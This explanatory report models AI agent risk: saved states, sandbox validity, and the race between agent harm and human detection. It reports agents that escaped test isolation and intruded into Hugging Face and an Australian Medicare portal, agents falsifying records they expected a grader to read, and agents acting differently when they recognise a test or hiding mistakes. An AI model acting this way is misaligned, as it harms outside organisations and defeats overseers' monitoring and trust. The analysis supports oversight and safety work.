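Running programs are harder to save than files. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of how useful saved points are to coding agents, archives the files and the transcript but not the programs in memory. Saving takes about four seconds on average and restoring about ten. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training software agents, forbids background programs, so everything that has to persist is on disk. This makes copying reliable, but an agent that normally keeps a server running would have to work differently in the test.

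In *TimeTravelContainer*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy a whole running container, an isolated environment that holds programs along with their memory, files and internal network connections. The copies share any memory that none of them has changed. For a chip-design program, this cut the copying time from 86.5 seconds to 1.03, so a thousand copies would take 17 minutes instead of 24 hours. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) report that returning to a saved state takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, though Guo and colleagues object that systems of this kind need a modified operating system or special privileges. At these speeds, copying takes little time compared with running the agent afterwards.

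Identical copies can still end differently. Zhuang and colleagues ran every combination of task, model and strategy in their main comparison three times. All three runs agreed on success or failure in only 75 per cent of the 656 combinations, even though the models were set to always choose the most probable token. *RippleCP* had no control over the model's random choices, so the measured benefit of a saved point sometimes changed sign between repetitions.

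The tree has to represent this variation, which makes it harder to build. In the tank example, the program could set the valve to "stuck" in one copy and multiply its probability by 0.01. With an agent, the program usually has to continue several copies and count how often each action occurs. If an action has a probability of 0.05, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of ten copies will take it. The analyst could force the action by writing it into one copy's context, but would then need another way to find its probability.

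### Effects that a restore can't undo

AgentRewind can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back a request the agent has already sent to an outside service. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves its state, gets the school's approval and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then returns to the saved state to look at a second supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay both suppliers.

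Their solution is a record that the agent can't change. Before a restore, a checker uses the record to list every way the task can still finish within the rules. It rejects the restore if a result the school still requires has become impossible. The restored agent also reuses the old approval instead of requesting a new one.

This is the right behaviour for an agent spending real money, but the branches of an event tree are alternatives, so the branch in which the school buys from the second supplier should contain no payment to the first. If the first payment has really happened, a restore cannot create that branch. The analyst has to either connect both copies to imitation suppliers or stop each branch before the payment.

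Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, distinguishes seven meanings of replaying a run. The easiest to achieve is reproducing the same stored data, and one of the hardest is finding the outside world in the state that the log implies. He tested his own software on 5,540 public logs, cutting each log at every possible point. The software could rebuild the recorded state at all 317,296 cuts. But 11 per cent of the cuts separated a request to a model from its answer, so the run couldn't continue from there. Another 38 per cent allowed the run to continue only if the software reused a recorded answer instead of asking the model again. None of the 121 copied runs in the data crossed an outside effect such as a payment, so they provide no evidence about whether the outside world would match the log.

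Users can't be restored either. In *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, a simulated user replies afresh in each continuation. Before the agent acts, the program checks the restored state against records such as earlier tool outputs and database values. Even so, a later replay can turn out differently if a command depends on the network.

An agent's run can be repeated exactly when its whole environment is a program. *ChemWorld* (2026), a set of simulated chemistry experiments for agents, rebuilds its environment from recorded random seeds and accepts a replay only if every compared value matches. A company's live systems have no such seeds, so runs on them can't be repeated this way.

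### The agent as its own simulator

A good reply to these difficulties is that a real agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, is a better simulator than any physics code. A reactor simulator approximates the reactor with equations because testing a meltdown on a real one is impractical, whereas a sandbox runs the actual model with its actual software. The agent's errors can therefore build on each other without anyone having to write an equation for its context. The company can also repeat the run thousands of times.

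The reply is convincing for the agent but not for its surroundings, which are still an imitation. In the 82 engineering tasks, for example, the test environment described the first requirement the agent had missed after each failed submission. Customers and billing systems rarely provide such feedback, so the success rates may overstate how well the agent would do in ordinary work. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on outside checks to identify stalled runs.

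Simulated users can cause a similar error. Suppose an agent wrongly proposes to delete customer records in 2 per cent of runs. If the simulated user refuses nine times out of ten but a busy employee refuses only six, the test gives a probability of harm of 0.002 when the real probability is 0.008.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the 22 experts at a workshop raised this concern. They thought test results were useful for showing that a capability exists, but not for estimating how likely or how serious its use in practice would be. The report does not measure the effect, so its size for any particular agent remains an open question.

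The error could be large. Suppose an agent does harm in 0.1 per cent of the runs it believes are tests and 1 per cent of those it believes are real work. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the sandbox estimate is 0.19 per cent. If it never mistakes real work for a test, the true figure is 1 per cent, about five times as high. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

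To validate the sandbox, the company would have to compare it with real jobs. It could start with common events, such as retries or requests for confirmation. If the sandbox predicts that the agent asks for confirmation in 30 per cent of jobs, the company could measure the true share to within about 6 percentage points by checking 200 real jobs. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of partial validation when there are too few outcomes to test a whole model.

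Some of the sandbox runs should also start from states saved during real jobs, because an invented starting point may omit old files or half-finished work. The company would need to repeat the comparison every time it changed the model.

Harm is much harder to check. If harm occurs in one job in a thousand, as the sandbox predicts, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 3,000 real jobs. A clear disagreement between the sandbox and real jobs on common events would be a good reason not to trust the sandbox's figure for rare harm, though agreement wouldn't prove that figure right.

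### Static models in current AI risk assessment

Researchers who estimate the risks of AI to society also have far too many scenarios to model. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list every way that AI could do harm, so they sample the possibilities with a taxonomy of what a system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor raises one factor at a time to its highest plausible level, holding the rest fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible.

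They accept less detail about each path in return for wider coverage. The approach may reveal a branch that the analyst overlooked, which cut-offs and merging can't do because they only reduce an existing tree, but it doesn't supply the order or timing that a dynamic tree needs.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the damage from misuse of AI, mainly in cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage from each success. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations. They remove the implausible or historically rare ones, then choose those in which AI would help attackers most or make something new possible.

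This works like a probability cut-off, except that nobody knows how much probability it discards. They admit that the selection favours familiar kinds of attack, but argue that new kinds probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument is reasonable for one year but gets weaker over longer periods.

Murray and colleagues decided against Markov models and Petri nets because these have too many states and need numbers that people rarely observe. Instead they use a static Bayesian network, a diagram without loops in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. This seems sensible when experts have to supply most of the numbers, especially since one model can take them up to a month of part-time work.

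To test the review process, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right. They also warn that if tests underestimate what AI models can do, for example because a model deliberately performs badly, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low.

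Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots, whereas real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. They consider it technically feasible to add time and feedback, but this would require many more uncertain parameters. Even without feedback, a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. They also describe the alternative of keeping the models static and updating them often. Neither static nor dynamic models can be checked against the catastrophes they are meant to predict, because those haven't happened.

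This argument against dynamic models is strongest for catastrophes, where most of the numbers are expert guesses. It is weaker for a single company's agent, because the company can measure many of them by running the agent. The eight-state model of write access, backup and records has at most 56 probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a thousand runs of fifty steps would give the company 50,000 steps to estimate them from. A move that happens once in 100,000 steps would probably not appear in those runs, so the company would still need guided sampling or expert judgement for the rarest moves.

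## The race between an AI failure and human detection, 2026

When a monitor raises an alert, the agent keeps working until somebody reads the alert, decides that it is serious and shuts the agent down. A mistake therefore does lasting harm if the agent can do that harm in less time than it takes for the monitor to notice the mistake and for people to respond.

Suppose that harm comes 30 minutes after the agent's first mistake on average. The monitor takes 10 minutes on average to raise an alert, and an engineer then takes another 20 on average to stop the agent. These figures are invented, and the three times are assumed to be independent and exponentially distributed. The alert comes before the harm with probability (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/30), or 0.75. Exponential times are memoryless, so if the alert comes first, the harm is still 30 minutes away on average, and the engineer stops the agent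 in time with probability (1/20) / (1/20 + 1/30), or 0.6. The company therefore stops the agent before the harm with probability 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45, and the harm comes first with probability 0.55.

If the agent works twice as fast, harm comes after 15 minutes on average. The same calculation then gives 0.74, although the monitor and the engineer are no slower.

### Why equal averages are not enough

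In the first race, detection and response together take 30 minutes on average, the same as the harm. The company still loses more than half the time, because a few very slow harms pull up the average and half of all harms come within 21 minutes. To win half the time, it would have to cut its average to 25 minutes. A more regular response wouldn't help. If stopping the agent always took exactly 30 minutes, harm would come first 63 per cent of the time.

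An even race would be a poor target, since the company would lose half the time. To lose only one race in twenty, it would have to cut the average total time for detection and response to about 1.6 minutes. To lose only one in a hundred, it would have to cut that average to 18 seconds. When the chance of losing is small, it roughly equals the average time to stop the agent divided by the average time to harm.

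### The race as a gate and as a chain

A dynamic fault tree models the race with a priority-OR gate, which fails if its left input, "harm done", occurs before its right input, "agent stopped". An analyst who gives the right input a single exponential time with a mean of 30 minutes will get a failure probability of 0.50 instead of 0.55, because stopping the agent takes two steps, detection and response. A cold spare gate can model both steps, with detection as the main part and response as the spare. This gives the correct probability, but a reader may find it odd that catching the agent counts as a failure.

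A Markov chain is easier to read here. Its four states are "mistake undetected", "alert raised", "agent stopped" and "harm done". The chain moves from "alert raised" to "agent stopped" at a rate of 1/20 per minute, and from each of the first two states to "harm done" at 1/30 per minute.

In this chain, the 0.55 chance of harm consists of a 0.25 chance of harm before the monitor notices the mistake and a 0.30 chance of harm after the alert. An instant monitor would reduce the total to 0.40, and a program that stopped the agent as soon as the alert went out would reduce it to 0.25. Automating the stop would therefore help this company more than buying a better monitor.

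### Where the simple race goes wrong

The table changes one thing at a time in the original example.

| Change | Probability that harm comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Nobody reads one alert in five | 0.64 |
| Alerts queue for a single reviewer | 0.75 |
| The agent hides its mistakes, so detection takes three times as long | 0.70 |

In both the gate and the chain, every alert eventually gets a response. An analyst can correct this in the chain by sending a fifth of the alerts to a state with no stop transition.

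The queue is harder to include, because it depends on what other agents are doing. In the table, the reviewer gets two alerts an hour, nearly all of them false alarms, and spends an average of 20 minutes on each, so the average time from alert to decision is an hour. Halving the number of alerts would cut that to 30 minutes and the chance of harm to 0.63. A more sensitive monitor can therefore increase the chance of harm, because the extra alerts delay each decision. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from a coalition of companies and research groups, warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people who run it.

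The gate treats harm and detection as independent, which is wrong for an agent that behaves differently when it expects someone to check its work. The chain can give each state its own rates, but someone has to measure them, and tests on an agent that isn't hiding anything will give the wrong rates.

Both models also assume that harm happens at one moment. If an agent instead leaks 100 customer records a minute from its first mistake, the loss starts at once and grows until somebody stops the agent. The expected loss then depends only on the average time taken to stop it, so an average of 30 minutes means an average loss of 3,000 records, however the individual times vary. If the leak speeds up steadily, long delays matter more, and the expected loss is 56 per cent higher than if every stop took exactly 30 minutes.

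### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Agents it had meant to isolate reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report, except for the time of the last recorded action, which comes from a Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

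| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet by an unapproved route, and an internal team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
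| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action in the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert at OpenAI, about activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection and tells Hugging Face |
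| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The intrusion lasted about 58 hours from the first access to internal data to the last action. OpenAI didn't begin stopping the runs until eight and a half days after that first access and five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. During those five and a half hours, agents took control of more of OpenAI's systems, and the company's own timeline has eight entries for that period.

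This incident has several possible moments of detection, whereas the simple race has only one. The alert of 27 June came within about a day of agents gaining administrator access to an internal service. By that measure, detection was fairly quick, and the failure was the decision to let the run continue. Measured from the first unapproved access in May to the discovery on 20 July, detection took eight weeks. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents got out in July by a different route after OpenAI had closed the earlier one. Still, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

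Something similar happened at Hugging Face. Several of its security systems picked up signs of the intrusion, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT firm noze's summary of Hugging Face's later report. Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on 13 July. The intrusion had run over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert will now page somebody within minutes on any day. At both companies, much of the delay came after the first signals, in the step that the chain represents as its stop transition.

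*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also provides independent evidence about the start of the attack. It reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, the organisation behind the time horizons. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages since 8 July and that about 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July. It did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so the times for those rest on the company's own account.

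Two of the investigators' findings don't fit a simple race between failure and detection. Activity fell on 12 July, a week before OpenAI knew about the attack, because many agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. A run that ends by itself is a third possible outcome, and a company that counts it as a successful stop will overrate its response. Agents also tried to alter their records because they wrongly believed that the test's grader would read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. This is direct evidence that an agent's behaviour can depend on who it expects to be checking.

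OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first data from Hugging Face. For the agent in the opening example, a stop that always took an hour would come too late 86 per cent of the time. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but the company made the claim already knowing what to look for.

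### The Medicare portal, June 2026

During an internal test, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what happened next. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) gives the date of public disclosure.

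| Time (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline |
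| 24 September | The Australian government discloses the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Its email reporting the breach then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

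The agent had taken its data long before anyone looked, so none of these delays affected the first race. (OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.) They affected a second race, between the repair of the portal and the next intruder. The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. If somebody else would find the same weakness once a year on average, the chance of a second break-in was 21 per cent over those 88 days and 9 per cent over the 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident. The yearly rate is invented, but it gives an idea of the risk that late notice can add even when the agent has stopped.

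The 54 days also measure something different from the delays at Hugging Face. No alarm went off, and OpenAI found the breach by searching records of old runs, so the figure depends mainly on when it searched. If the same search had found a breach from 10 August, the detection time would have been two days, even though the monitoring was no better.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

These cases show that detection can take days or months, even at a company with its own security staff and monitoring tools. We can't infer from them how often it takes that long. Suppose monitors catch 950 out of 1,000 failures within ten minutes and the other 50 take a month to detect. If companies disclose only those 50, detection will appear from the public record to take a month.

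Undetected failures cause the opposite error, making detection look faster than it is. Suppose that detection takes 12 months on average, and we look at failures that happened three months ago. Only 22 per cent will have come to light, after 1.4 months on average. The Medicare breach could easily have stayed hidden. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might not have come to light without OpenAI's email.

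By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Those cases would make a larger sample, but it would not be representative. Australia is considering making reports of AI-related security incidents compulsory, and OpenAI says it would welcome this. The most useful reports for estimating rates would be of routine cases in which a monitor raised an alert and somebody stopped the agent before it did any harm.

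OpenAI ran the July tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, so the delays in those tests may differ from those for a customer's agent. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants incident investigations to establish which safeguards were active and says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Measuring a detection curve

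A company can get better data by running drills. It plants a harmless imitation of a serious error at a known time, then records when the alert goes out, when a person opens it, when that person decides what to do, and when the agent stops. Some drills should fall at night and at weekends, and the staff on call shouldn't know about them in advance. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test its detection, which could supply part of this data.

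The company has to keep the drills that nobody noticed. Suppose it runs ten. The monitor catches six, after 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 45 minutes. Two runs end undetected after 10 minutes, and two are still undetected when the drill ends after an hour. The six successes average 15.5 minutes, and an exponential curve with that mean would leave only 2 per cent of errors undetected after an hour. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to handle incomplete times, counts each unfinished run for as long as it lasted:

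0.7 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.28

The 0.7 is the share still undetected after the first three catches. The two short runs then drop out, leaving five, and each later catch removes one more. The estimated share still undetected after an hour is 28 per cent, fourteen times the figure from the successes alone.

Ten drills are too few for a reliable curve. To be 95 per cent confident that the monitor catches at least 19 in 20 errors within ten minutes, the company would need 59 drills in a row without a miss. It also needs a curve for the time from an agent's first mistake to irreversible harm. It could estimate this from sandbox runs, subject to the limits of sandbox testing.

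Ordinary logs may not show when an agent made its first mistake. Partnership on AI reports in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that today's agent software doesn't consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring. A company that doesn't know when the first mistake happened can measure how quickly it responds to an alert, but not how long the agent had been going wrong before the alert.

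### Which agents need real-time detection

Partnership on AI defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it happens, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. It notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and proposes three criteria for deciding where monitoring is most needed.

- **Stakes** are how serious a failure would be. Access to sensitive financial data counts as high, and scheduling a meeting as low. In the race, this is the cost of losing.
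- **Reversibility** is how easily somebody can undo an action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible. This criterion determines whether there is a deadline at all, since a late stop does little damage if the company can restore everything.
- **Affordances** are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing and combining its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. More of them generally means more routes to harm, and failures that are harder to spot.

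The criteria are sensible, but the two incidents suggest applying them with care. Partnership on AI lists work in a sandbox or test environment as an example of reversible action, and both incidents began in tests. Looking up figures on medical spending also sounds low-stakes. An assessor who judged these agents by their assigned tasks might have given them little monitoring. It would be safer to judge stakes and reversibility by what the agent could reach if it left its task, so affordances are the criterion to check first.

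For irreversible actions, a company can often avoid the race. If a person must approve each payment before it goes through, the agent's speed no longer matters. A check that misses one bad payment in twenty would leave a 0.05 chance of harm, compared with 0.55 in the race, but it would also delay every good payment. This works only for actions that somebody thought to make subject to approval. Madhulika Srikumar, lead author on the Partnership on AI report, argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints depend on people being able to predict failures, and that monitoring is for the failures they can't predict. A rule about payments would not have delayed an agent that was looking for health statistics.
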